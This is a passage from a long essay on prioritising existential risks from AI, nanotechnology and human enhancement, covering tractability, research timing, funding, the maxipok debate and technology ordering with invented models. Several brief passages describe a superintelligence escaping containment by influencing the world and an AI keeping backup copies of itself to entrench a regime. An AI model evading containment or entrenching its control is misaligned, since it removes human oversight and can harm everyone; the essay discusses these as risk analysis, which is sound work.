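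If returns are logarithmic, it is an extreme claim that nanotechnology is 30 times less tractable than AI. If doubling the AI field removed 10% of its risk, doubling the nanotechnology field would remove only a third of 1%, and removing 10% would take 30 doublings, or about a billion times as much work. Few soluble problems are that hard, but a problem can be if nobody knows how to begin. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because nobody there had a way to attack them. Nanotechnology may be partly in this position. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that he knew of no technical research agenda for making APM safe, whereas AI already had several. A new nanotechnology researcher would therefore have to work out what to study first, while a new AI researcher could join an existing project.

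### Early work or late work?

The worked example treats a year of research as equally useful whenever it happens. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that its value can vary tenfold depending on when it is done. His main reason for waiting is that people see distant threats less clearly than close ones, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe, then learn that another risk was greater, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to solve the problem anyway. Ord thinks specific research done decades ahead could easily be less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

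He also gives four reasons to start early:

- Course setting: if a movement is working on the wrong problem, it wastes less by finding out sooner.
- Self-improvement: a person who learns a skill at 25 can use it for longer than one who learns it at 50.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people could lead to 100 hours of work later, although growing too fast can damage a movement.
- Serial depth: some steps have to follow one another, as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, and hiring more people later will not make up for a late start.

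Ord was least sure about research whose steps must be done in order, because he didn't know how many years ahead it needs to begin. In 2014 he expected most of the AI risk to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey of experts. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting people, and leaving most research on particular risks until later.

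That decade is over, and AI is much closer. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord now gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. He thinks people cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until the changes have begun, and by then only hasty responses will be possible. If experts gave a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town would have to plan for an eruption even though the volcano might stay quiet.

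Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into the possibility that artificial general intelligence arrives early than its probability alone would justify, since people would be least prepared then. He also warns against preparing only for that case, because starting a research field or training students takes years to produce results, but those results can grow enormously. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage giving to the poorest countries, and which more than 10,000 people have since joined. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away, which would leave time for such projects.

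Waiting makes more sense for nanotechnology, because its development would probably give years of public warning. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it has a 1.5% chance of arriving by 2040. A funder can pay for ten worker-years of research on nanotechnology policy now, or employ one person to watch the field and pay for the research if signs of its arrival appear. Research done now to prepare for arrival by 2040 would be unnecessary in 98.5% of cases. If the watcher has a 90% chance of seeing the signs in time, waiting leaves the world unprepared in only 0.15% of cases, and the ten worker-years can go to something else unless they are needed.

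Monitoring is useful only if it gives warning early enough. Five years' notice would be too little for a treaty that takes eight years to negotiate, and monitoring might miss a secret government programme entirely. Some slow groundwork is therefore worth doing in advance, such as deciding which laboratory results would count as a warning and training a few people to understand them. AI, by contrast, needs most people working on the problem now and a few preparing in case advanced AI takes longer to arrive than expected.

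### What funders and advisers decided

In 2015, Open Philanthropy considered four things a donor could do about APM: help scientists agree on whether it is feasible, support policy research, support development of the technology, or monitor progress. Its staff thought policy research might have little effect until scientists agreed more about feasibility. They could not tell whether faster development would make the world safer or more dangerous, and they were still asking whether anything done at the time could reduce the risk directly. They concluded that APM received little attention but "does not yet pose a significant risk". In the framework's terms, they found that the problem was neglected, its importance was still low, and its tractability was unknown.

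Ben Snodin, the Rethink Priorities researcher who made the 2022 forecast of arrival dates, was somewhat more favourable. He proposed that two or three people should each spend at least half their time on nanotechnology strategy within three years, with perhaps the equivalent of four full-time workers after five. Even so, he would have ranked nanotechnology a little below AI safety, AI governance and biological risks for a new researcher equally suited to all four. He thought the field could recruit enough people who were better suited to it. He also worried that publicity, especially about weapons, might attract money to the technology and bring the danger closer.

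80,000 Hours relied heavily on both assessments. Using Snodin's figures, it estimated that around one full-time equivalent was working on nanotechnology strategy in 2022, and said there should be at least two or three. In a version of its profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, it rated the problem "potentially top depending on fit". On its own website, it gives the lower rating of "sometimes recommended", because it sees fewer good opportunities than in its top-priority areas.

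These proposals are for far fewer people than the 58 that the worked example would assign to nanotechnology. The gap is mainly due to three things that the simple division of risk by effort leaves out: the lack of a clear plan, the likelihood of a warning and the risk of doing harm. These are good reasons to start small, but not to leave the work to one person, who might resign or change fields.

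AI safety is a much larger field, with about 1,100 full-time workers in a rough 2025 count, up from about 400 in 2022. Of the 1,100, about 600 did technical research and 500 did other work such as policy. The real ratio of AI safety workers to nanotechnology strategy workers is therefore close to the 1,000 to one in the invented example, unless nanotechnology strategy has grown a lot since 2022.

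Funding is similarly skewed toward AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin* records that Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and that Macroscopic planned to donate $100 million in 2026. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money in 2025 went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity. FAR.AI, a single research organisation, obtained more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Outsiders cannot give a reliable total. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025, but according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, it is unclear how much of its unpublished grantmaking went to AI safety.

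AI safety may soon be much less neglected. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, suggests that the field could be heading for a "funding shock", based on a speculative model of how much new wealth donors might give away. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in effort would cut the value of adding one more worker to a tenth. A donor who expects that increase should favour work that newcomers will need, such as training supervisors, or problems that the new donors are likely to ignore.

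Human enhancement is harder to assess this way because the best-known surveys give no risk figure for it, but the framework can still show how large the risk would have to be. If 20 people worked on its dangers (another invented number), a risk of 0.05% by 2040 would be enough to make the next worker there as valuable as the next AI worker in the example. Almost any speculative danger could meet such a low threshold if hardly anyone worked on it. But counting only 20 people would leave out the bioethicists, geneticists and fertility clinic regulators who already deal with many of the hazards. It is also not obvious whether the work should try to slow enhancement, since that could delay its benefits too.

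Funders can wait and watch genetic enhancement because it works slowly. Drugs or implants that let a government control people's desires would leave less time to respond, so they are a better subject for early research. On present evidence, AI should get the great majority of new effort, because it is near and researchers already have projects to work on. Nanotechnology and enhancement each need a few people to watch for signs of change and decide in advance what they would recommend.

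### The maxipok rule

Funders also have to decide what makes work important. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, is that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In an earlier paper, quoted in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, he wrote that for a certain kind of utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". The rule follows from Parfit's point that a great deal of history could still lie ahead, so even a small improvement in humanity's chance of survival is worth more than almost anything else a donor could buy.

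Maxipok would change the priority of some projects. Preventing a permanent tyranny could rank above preventing a nanofactory war that might kill a billion people but leave survivors able to rebuild.

One objection is that this neglects people alive now. A donor who followed the rule strictly might spend money on a tiny reduction in extinction risk instead of on a cheap medicine. Defenders can reply that extinction would kill present people too. With eight billion people alive, lowering its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, without counting anyone unborn. If the AI catastrophe in the worked example killed everyone, one extra worker would save about 29,000. This reply works when the probabilities are that high, but then the donor doesn't need maxipok, because ordinary concern for living people is reason enough to fund the same work. The conflict remains when the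 reduction is so small that only future generations make it worthwhile. Maxipok is also a rule for impartial giving, and it doesn't cancel people's duties to their families or a government's duties to its citizens.

Multiplying an enormous future by a tiny probability also makes the answer very sensitive to errors in the probability. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives and a project has a one in ten billion chance of preventing extinction, the project would save a million lives on average. If the chance were really one in ten trillion, it would save 1,000, and no experiment could distinguish between those two probabilities. The project might even do harm, for example by publicising a weapon that nobody else had thought of.

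Supporters of work on AI can answer that their case uses probabilities of several per cent. One worker's share is small, but in the example doubling the whole field would lower the risk by half a percentage point. Similarly, each firefighter in a large city prevents a small share of its deaths, but people don't usually call the fire service a gamble on tiny probabilities. This is a good defence of AI safety as a field, but it gives less support to work on nanotechnology, where the probability of arrival by 2040 and the effect of the work are both rough guesses. A funder should not let the size of the future make up for weak evidence about both.

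A high estimate of risk can also weaken the case for maxipok. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) reaches this conclusion by extending a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. If humanity runs a one in six risk of extinction every century for ever, it will survive five more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that to six. If the risk were only one in 100 every century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 99 to 100. The gain is only one century in both cases, because the danger returns in 2100.

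Removing this century's risk brings a huge gain only if this century is much more dangerous than later ones. If the risk is one in six now but falls to one in 10,000 per century afterwards, removing the present risk adds about 1,667 centuries to humanity's expected future. The case for maxipok therefore depends on whether humanity can reach lasting safety, as well as on how large the danger is today. Someone who expects AI to be a single dangerous transition has more reason to accept the rule than someone who expects an equally dangerous invention every few decades.

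MacAskill and Guive Assadi make a different objection in Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026). They think the rule assumes the future will be either near-perfect or worthless, when many outcomes could fall in between. They imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If survival under the present system is worth 100, keeping that system is worth 99 on average and the world government is worth 95. Under Maxipok, the world government is still the better choice, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

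MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could stop dictatorships from falling and cultures from changing. That would undermine a defender's possible reply that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. An AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping backup copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. A dictator who seized power for only ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and then acquire such a system. MacAskill and Assadi would extend the list of priorities to any event that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in 1,000.

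Their example is a convincing argument against maxipok as a strict rule, although a donor would struggle to measure a 5% loss in the value of civilisation, let alone a 0.1% loss. Without the rule, AI would still come first among the three technologies, because it could both endanger humanity's survival and make a bad government permanent. Human enhancement would get more weight, since a decision about who may alter other people's desires could shape the future for a very long time even if it never put anyone's life at risk.

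## Does it matter which technology arrives first?

Each of these technologies could make the others more or less dangerous, but ranking risks by size and neglectedness treats them as separate problems. A safe superintelligence might design defences against nanotechnological weapons, while nanofactories might build powerful computers for an AI that nobody understood. The order in which the technologies arrive could therefore change the total risk, even if the danger of each one on its own stayed the same.

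### Changing the order instead of imposing a ban

Bostrom expected some people to evade bans, so he proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Evasion matters less for some technologies than for self-replicating machines. For example, the ozone layer can recover even if a few factories keep making the chemicals that damage it. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it. In biotechnology, he wanted faster work on vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and slower work on biological weapons.

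The history of bans mostly supports him. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to stop technologies and finds that no ban worked completely. The US government failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because people could easily copy the software. Recreational drugs have survived decades of enforcement because so many people want them. Bans on human cloning and on lasers designed to blind soldiers have worked much better, but few people wanted either. Sandberg concludes that a ban has the best chance when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when demand is low, and when a single authority decides and enforces the rules.

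Advanced AI needs large, visible data centres, which would make a ban easier, but companies and governments want the technology badly and no single authority could enforce the rules. Ord is more hopeful, saying in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty on it between the United States and China are both possible. Bostrom's argument does not rule this out, because he was writing mainly about technologies that do not need large facilities.

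Speeding up a protective technology is often easier than stopping a dangerous one. Sandberg's best example is solar power, where the price of a panel has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled. Ten doublings would therefore cut the price by almost 90%. A protective technology can also succeed with only one supporter. If nine of ten funders wrongly reject a new vaccine, the tenth can still pay for it, whereas preventing a dangerous experiment requires every laboratory that could do it to refuse.

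Sandberg describes several ways in which one technology can make another less dangerous. A safety technology, such as a code lock on a nuclear weapon, modifies the dangerous technology. A defensive technology protects people without modifying the dangerous one, and a substitute does the same job with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal. Timing can matter a great deal. Sandberg points out that Europeans could have prevented the massive pandemics in the Americas if they had invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages.

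People who want a technology to arrive later may not care about the order. *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* separates three reasons for preferring a major advance in AI in 50 years to one in five: something else may need to happen first, the change may need to be gradual, or a later date may be better for its own sake. Whether nanotechnology precedes AI matters only to people who want something else to happen first.

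### Why put superintelligence before nanotechnology?

In his 2002 argument, Bostrom assumed that people would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived first and went well, it could advise on policy and speed up research on nanotechnology. This would shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate defences against them. If nanotechnology arrived first, people would have to build those defences without its help, and would still face superintelligence afterwards. Bostrom saw little that nanotechnology could do to make superintelligence safer.

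Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He thought the order should depend on whether success with one technology would help with the other, not on which was more dangerous. He expected safe AI to help considerably with nanotechnology, and could not see how nanotechnology would make it easier to build safe AI. He also doubted the standard plan of developing nanotechnological shields before weapons, because defence has usually needed more sophisticated technology than attack, as with bulletproof vests, which came centuries after guns.

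Nanotechnology could make AI more dangerous by providing better computers. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of chapter 14 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), explains why he thought this would probably be bad. Developers with more computing power can rely more on brute force, so they need less understanding of the systems they build. Plentiful hardware could also let a new AI improve faster, leaving people less time to respond. It would also help small projects compete, and Bostrom expected these to be less careful about safety.

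In *A conversation with Dr. Nick Bostrom* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), Bostrom listed better computer hardware among the existential risks of nanotechnology, though arms races and grey goo troubled him more. He thought faster progress towards nanotechnology would probably increase existential risk overall. The computers in Drexler's design would do hundreds or thousands of times as much work per watt as today's AI chips, although the units are not quite comparable. But developers have already used enormous data centres full of ordinary chips to build AI systems that they understand poorly, so nanocomputers would now worsen an existing problem.

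Bostrom allowed one exception, for people who think superintelligence should come from uploaded humans. They might want nanotechnology first because it would make whole brain emulation much easier. He examined this route more closely in 2014. Emulations might inherit human values, but humans are often unkind, and nobody knows how a modified emulation would behave. Research on emulation might also lead to "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without reproducing a person. Bostrom thought this outcome would probably be bad.

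Emulation might also be followed by a second transition, to AI. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the transition to emulation carries 5%. Developing emulation first would then reduce the total risk only if the later transition to AI carried a risk below about 5.3%. The risk may be that low because emulated researchers could think fast enough to keep up with an AI, but Bostrom found the overall effect unclear.

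### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's book also distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. For example, an asteroid is about twice as likely to strike in the next 20 years as in the next 10. A step risk, which Ord calls a transition risk, comes from going through a transition once, and its size depends on how well people have prepared. For example, someone crossing a minefield does not halve the danger by running twice as fast.

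Nanotechnology without defences would be a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence would be a step risk. The chance of surviving both is

survival = (1 − a) × (1 − s)^t

where a is the risk from the transition to AI, s is the yearly risk while the world has nanotechnology but no defences against it, and t is the number of years that this lasts. Suppose that s is 1%, and that defences take 20 years to build without AI or two years with it. These figures are invented, as are those for AI in the table.

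| | AI first | Nanotechnology first |
|---|---|---|
| Years without defences | 2 | 20 |
| Chance of surviving those years | 98.0% | 81.8% |
| Overall survival if AI carries a 10% risk in either order | 88.2% | 73.6% |
| Overall survival if AI carries a 20% risk when it comes first and 4% when it comes second | 78.4% | 78.5% |

If the order doesn't change the risk from AI, AI should come first, because that avoids 18 dangerous years. In the bottom row, researchers use the delay to make AI much safer, just enough to cancel the advantage of putting AI first. The 18 extra years reduce humanity's chance of survival by about a sixth. So if the risk from AI arriving first were below about 16.5%, putting nanotechnology first would be worse even if the delay made AI perfectly safe.

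That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed 1% yearly risk from unprotected nanotechnology. At 0.1%, it would be better for nanotechnology to arrive first if the delay cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 8.4%. The conclusion also depends on when AI arrives. If AI came only five years after nanotechnology and took two more years to provide defences, the dangerous period would last seven years instead of 20. With a 1% yearly risk from nanotechnology and a 10% risk from AI, the chance of survival would then be 84%, much closer to the figure for AI first.

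Nobody has built a nanofactory, however, so delaying AI today would prolong our exposure to existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year of delay might well reduce the total risk, because AI is probably the largest step risk. But the gains from safety research should eventually shrink, until another year of waiting adds more risk from other inventions, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, than it removes from AI.

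Suppose that AI would carry a 10% risk today, that each year of delay removes 5% of whatever risk remains, and that other dangers carry a combined risk of 0.1% a year:

| Delay | Remaining risk from AI | Chance of surviving other dangers while waiting | Overall survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 1 year | 9.5% | 99.9% | 90.4% |
| 10 years | 6.0% | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| 32 years | 1.9% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
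| 100 years | 0.1% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 300 years | Almost 0 | 74.1% | 74.1% |

The best delay in this example is about 32 years, and a delay of a century is barely better than none. If the world already had nanotechnology without defences, and this carried a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, even a one-year delay would slightly lower the chance of survival, from 90% to 89.6%. The same delay could therefore be wise now but unwise once somebody has built a nanofactory.

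Bostrom judged the state risk of waiting to be low compared with the step risk from AI. *Superintelligence 27* gives an objection from Kenzi Amodei. We see no sign of alien civilisations among about 10²² visible stars, so something seems to stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space. If that obstacle lies in our future, it is more likely to be a danger that comes before AI than a superintelligence that destroys its makers and colonises the universe, because we would see the colonisation. Waiting would then be riskier than Bostrom assumed. But the obstacle may lie in our past, for example in the origin of life, or an AI might destroy its makers without ever leaving its planet. The objection is therefore a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but only a weak reason to hurry AI development.

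Developers may also use better safety methods to release systems sooner. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent from AI could easily be rational for humanity, but that selfish people who want to survive should be willing to accept more. Suppose a company will release a system once its risk falls to 5%. A better safety method might let it release the system a year earlier at the same risk. Spreading such methods therefore does not always reduce existential risk.

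### Bostrom's 2026 case for moving quickly

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks a narrower question, which is what timing would be best for people who are already alive. They will all die eventually without some great medical advance, so he compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". His simplest model compares life expectancy with and without it. If people can expect about 40 more years now, and 1,400 if superintelligence goes well, the gamble increases average life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

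1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

His fuller models allow for progress in safety, people caring less about distant years, and differences in the quality of life. He still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

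The 97% figure is hard to accept. In this model, the probability of catastrophe can equally represent the share of people who die when superintelligence arrives. By the same arithmetic, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of humanity at once so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years. The model also makes superintelligence look better if it ignores what other medicine could achieve. If ordinary research or narrower AI tools could raise life expectancy to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to about 86%. *Superintelligence 27* makes a similar point, that people who care only about the living should become more cautious once they have a fair chance of very long lives by other means.

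Even someone who counts only people alive today might choose to delay AI. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile, roughly, if it raises the chance of a good outcome by more than 0.8% of its present value. Suppose again that a year of research removes 5% of the risk from AI. If the risk is 10%, the chance of a good outcome rises from 90% to 90.5%, a relative increase of about 0.6%, and waiting isn't worth it. If the risk is 20%, the chance rises from 80% to 81%, a relative increase of about 1.3%, and waiting is better. Whether to wait therefore depends on how dangerous AI is now and how quickly researchers can make it safer.

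In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he belongs to the group whose interests Bostrom considers, but he fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he is 65. His reading fits the first half of Bostrom's plan better than the second, which includes a pause.

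*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not overturn Bostrom's earlier concern for existential risk, because it leaves future generations out. Bostrom writes in its online introduction that he had also planned to analyse the timing that would minimise existential risk, but set this aside for later work that might never get done. Anyone who accepts Parfit's reasons for caring about the whole future should expect that analysis to favour more caution, since a delay of 30 years is tiny compared with a billion years of possible history.

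### Can anyone control the order?

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) say in *Differential technology development* that reordering technologies requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change its timing relative to others. They find that each is "sometimes viable", and recommend the approach as one way of generating policies, which governments should then judge on wider grounds. The paper's original version adds that the approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. Its main example is low-emission energy, since solar and wind power became useful substitutes long after most countries had come to depend on fossil fuels.

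Predictions about a technology's effects can be badly wrong. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers then used it to develop stealth bombers. Prediction is easier when the danger follows from what a technology is for, or when the technology improves gradually. Physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a conventional one before anyone built one. Human enhancement is harder to judge because people disagree about whether its effects would be good, even when they agree on what those effects would be.

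Even people who agree on the best order may be unable to bring it about, because companies build what customers will buy and governments build what they think their rivals are building. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) treats this as a problem of aligning a society's values and institutions, including the market, with safer development. Taxes, liability for accidents and public research money could make protective work more profitable, but no person or country can set them worldwide.

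The technologies also share components. Faster chips help both AI developers and designers of molecular machines, and AI that predicts protein shapes already helps with early-stage nanotechnology. Bostrom thought a complete map of the connections in a human brain was fairly unlikely to lead to brain emulation but might speed up AI. Funding can have indirect effects too. He warned in 2015 that if one funder supports a safe part of biotechnology, others may move their money to a more dangerous related area.

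Slowing one developer may help a less careful one finish first. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of building superintelligence first and a 5% risk of causing a catastrophe if it does, while a careless rival has a 20% chance of being first and a 20% risk if it is. The total risk is 8%. If the careful developer pauses to cut its own risk to 4%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 50%, the total rises to 12%. This is a strong objection to pausing alone, but not to a pause that the rival also observes. The AI company leaders who called for a slower pace in 2026 said they wanted a joint pause.

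Adding protective work avoids much of this problem, because nobody else has to agree to it. Bostrom argued in 2015 that adding 100 talented people to AI safety and another 100 to AI development would reduce existential risk overall, even if faster AI development were harmful in itself. He reasoned that the additional people would speed up safety work far more than development, because the safety field was so much smaller.

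Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a programme on this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised and differential, and "acc" for acceleration. He wanted faster progress on technologies such as air filtration, vaccines and secure software, which protect people without giving anyone much power to attack or control others. His proposal is a useful alternative to Bostrom's universal surveillance, which would protect people from one another by giving a few officials enormous power. The Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, takes a similar approach in *Preparing for Launch* and says too few projects use AI to build technologies that help defence more than attack.

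*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence alone. If many people have access to powerful AI, threats of retaliation will not deter them all, so defences would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction. Suppose there are five such weapons, with an independent 80% chance of an adequate defence against each. The chance of being protected against all five is only about 33%. This is a good reason not to rely only on defence, but each defence still removes one route to disaster. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, could reduce some biological risks at little cost.

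### What follows if AI comes first?

AI will probably arrive before nanofactories, whether or not anyone plans it. In the 2022 forecast, roughly two thirds of nanotechnology's chance of arriving by 2040 came from futures in which AI arrives first and speeds up its development. In those futures, people would still have to develop the defences before the weapons.

Bostrom assumed that AI would shorten the period without defences. Suppose that, without AI, weapons would take five years to develop and defences would take 25, leaving a gap of 20 years. If AI made everything ten times faster, the gap would shrink to two years. But building and installing equipment worldwide might take 15 of the 25 years needed for defence, and AI might make that part only twice as fast. Weapons would then arrive after six months and defences after eight and a half years, so the gap would be eight years instead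 of two.

If the yearly risk were 1% and AI itself carried a 10% risk, the chance of survival would be 83%, still better than the 74% for nanotechnology first. But AI might also make each unprotected year more dangerous by helping many more people design weapons. If the yearly risk rose to 3%, the chance of survival would fall to 71%, and AI first would be the worse order. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if the first superintelligence is safe and its owners use it for defence before anyone else has a comparable system, and much weaker if AI speeds up everybody's research at once.

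In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably cause a general acceleration of this kind, and that a century of progress might take only a decade. Governments would have to respond much faster than they are used to. Countries signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs exploded. At ten times the speed, they would have had about two years and four months to negotiate it.

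MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the common view that everything depends on alignment and that a safe superintelligence would solve all the other problems. They argue that people would still face challenges including highly destructive weapons, concentration of power, the treatment of digital minds and the control of space. Some of these could wait until a superintelligence could help, but others would arise earlier or offer only a brief chance to act. For example, people may have only a brief chance to set rules about who can give orders to the most powerful systems, because whoever controls those systems first might be able to block any later rule.

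AI may improve for years, with each new system bringing another wave of inventions. People might then face several dangerous transitions, each with less time to prepare than the last. A pause before the first would help with the rest only if people used it to make lasting preparations, such as training inspectors, stockpiling protective equipment and securing agreements between governments.

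## Would enhancing people first make the other technologies safer?

If human enhancement produced wiser and more capable people before superintelligence or nanofactories arrived, they might be better than anyone alive today at foreseeing hazards, solving alignment and running institutions. But they might also invent these technologies sooner, and they could help only if they grew up in time.

### What cleverer people could do

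In 2002 Bostrom saw a strong initial case for pursuing intelligence augmentation "as vigorously as possible", because it could reduce many risks at once. People who reason better could help with asteroids, new viruses and dangers nobody has imagined yet, whereas an asteroid survey helps only with asteroids. He made the same case for information technology and surveillance, which he thought could make regulations easier to enforce.

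Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2009), a short essay rather than his later book of the same title, calls brainpower arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. It lists ways to raise brainpower, including genetic engineering and memory drugs as well as better infant nutrition, less pollution and enough sleep. Groups can also become cleverer, for example through anonymous peer review or a rule against personal attacks in scientific debate. Better peer review could help people already working on AI, while better infant nutrition, like embryo selection, could produce researchers only after the children had grown up.

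Intelligence is also useful for building weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of the twentieth century, worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped to shape American nuclear strategy. According to Bostrom, von Neumann reportedly thought it "absolutely certain" that there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die in it. Despite his intelligence, he did not reliably predict what would follow from the weapons he had helped to build.

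*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the arguments in the 2014 book, sets out how the principle of differential technological development can support arguments both for and against slowing cognitive enhancement. Enhancement is one path to superintelligence, but it could also help people learn to control a superintelligence. The principle cannot settle the question until someone estimates which effect is larger.

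### Would safety work gain more than AI development?

In the 2014 book, Bostrom imagines a change that speeds up everything equally. If AI developers and safety researchers both worked twice as fast, they would finish in the same order, and the world would be no better prepared. Enhancement reduces the risk from AI only if it speeds up safety work more than AI development.

Bostrom thought enhancing people first might make the other technologies safer, because some problems depend much more on insight than on trial and error. A mediocre aircraft engineer can build a safe plane after studying enough crashes, but nobody could learn from a superintelligence that killed everyone. As Betz sets out the argument, developers could try to contain such a system or choose its motives. Containment is unreliable because the system would probably see ways to influence the world that people had missed.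 Developers would therefore have to get its values right beforehand, by reasoning about a machine they had never seen.

An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that enhancement halves the time people need for thinking but does nothing to shorten experiments:

| Task | Years of thinking | Years of experiments | Total now | Total with enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building superintelligence | 10 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
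| Solving alignment, if it is mostly reasoning | 20 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Solving alignment, if half of it is experiments | 12 | 12 | 24 | 18 |

Without enhancement, superintelligence arrives four years before anyone has solved alignment. With enhancement, the solution arrives a year before superintelligence if alignment work is mostly reasoning, but three years after it if half the work is experimental. Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on existing models, so enhancement would probably help it less than Bostrom expected in 2014. However, AI development also depends heavily on computing power, which enhancing researchers would not directly increase. Enhancement may still help safety work more than AI development, but nobody has measured by how much.

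Other problems, such as the race among AI developers, are hard to solve even when everyone knows what should be done. Cleverer negotiators might invent better methods of inspection, but they would still work for the same rival companies and governments. The same is true of an arms race with nanofactories, which Phoenix expects to be driven by fear. Enhancement would reduce that danger mainly by helping people design defences, unless it also made them more trustworthy, which is the aim of moral enhancement.

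The result also depends on where the enhanced people work. About 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025, so another 1,000 exceptional researchers would nearly double that field, but would make much less difference to the far larger field of AI development. However, AI companies can offer very high salaries, and a programme that raised brilliant children could not control which jobs they took as adults. Bostrom accepted that cleverer people would make superintelligence arrive sooner, but he still thought it would be better, on balance, for a more competent generation to manage its arrival.

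### Genetic selection and editing

Ordinary embryo selection is too weak to change the outcome. With a gain of about 5 IQ points, a million selected children would include roughly 2,500 more people with IQs above 145 than a million others would. If IQ follows a normal curve, nearly 11 million people alive today are already above that level. Yudkowsky (2008) argued that unless enhancement produces minds beyond the existing human range, the same effort might be better spent finding an extremely clever living person and persuading them to work on the problem. This objection is very strong against embryo selection, because a recruit can start next month, while selected children would have to grow up first.

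This argument is weaker against repeated selection in the laboratory. If that raised average IQ by 65 points, as Shulman and Bostrom thought possible, and the spread stayed the same, about one child in 20 would score above 190, compared with about eight people alive today on a normal curve. The comparison is only illustrative, because IQ tests cannot measure such scores and the effects of the genetic variants that separate ordinary people may not keep adding up so far outside the normal range. But it explains why advocates are more interested in stem cells and editing than in the genetic scores that clinics sell now.

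Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment researcher who founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, is one of those advocates. He wants parents to have access to much stronger genetic methods, partly because he thinks many more people of exceptional ability would improve humanity's chances with AI. Others have proposed editing the brain cells of adults, which would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But researchers would have to deliver hundreds of edits safely to a large share of the brain's cells, and edits to variants that matter mainly while the brain is forming would come too late to help.

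In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce predicts that people will go much further. He expects "biohackers" to edit single genes, then clusters, then hundreds at a time, with limited AI helping them find mistakes. Each improvement would help them make the next, until people became superintelligent. This process resembles an AI improving its own design, but it is far slower. If each round requires a new generation, people would complete about four rounds in a century, while AI developers release new models every few months. Pearce's scenario would also require the AI to stay limited for a very long time.

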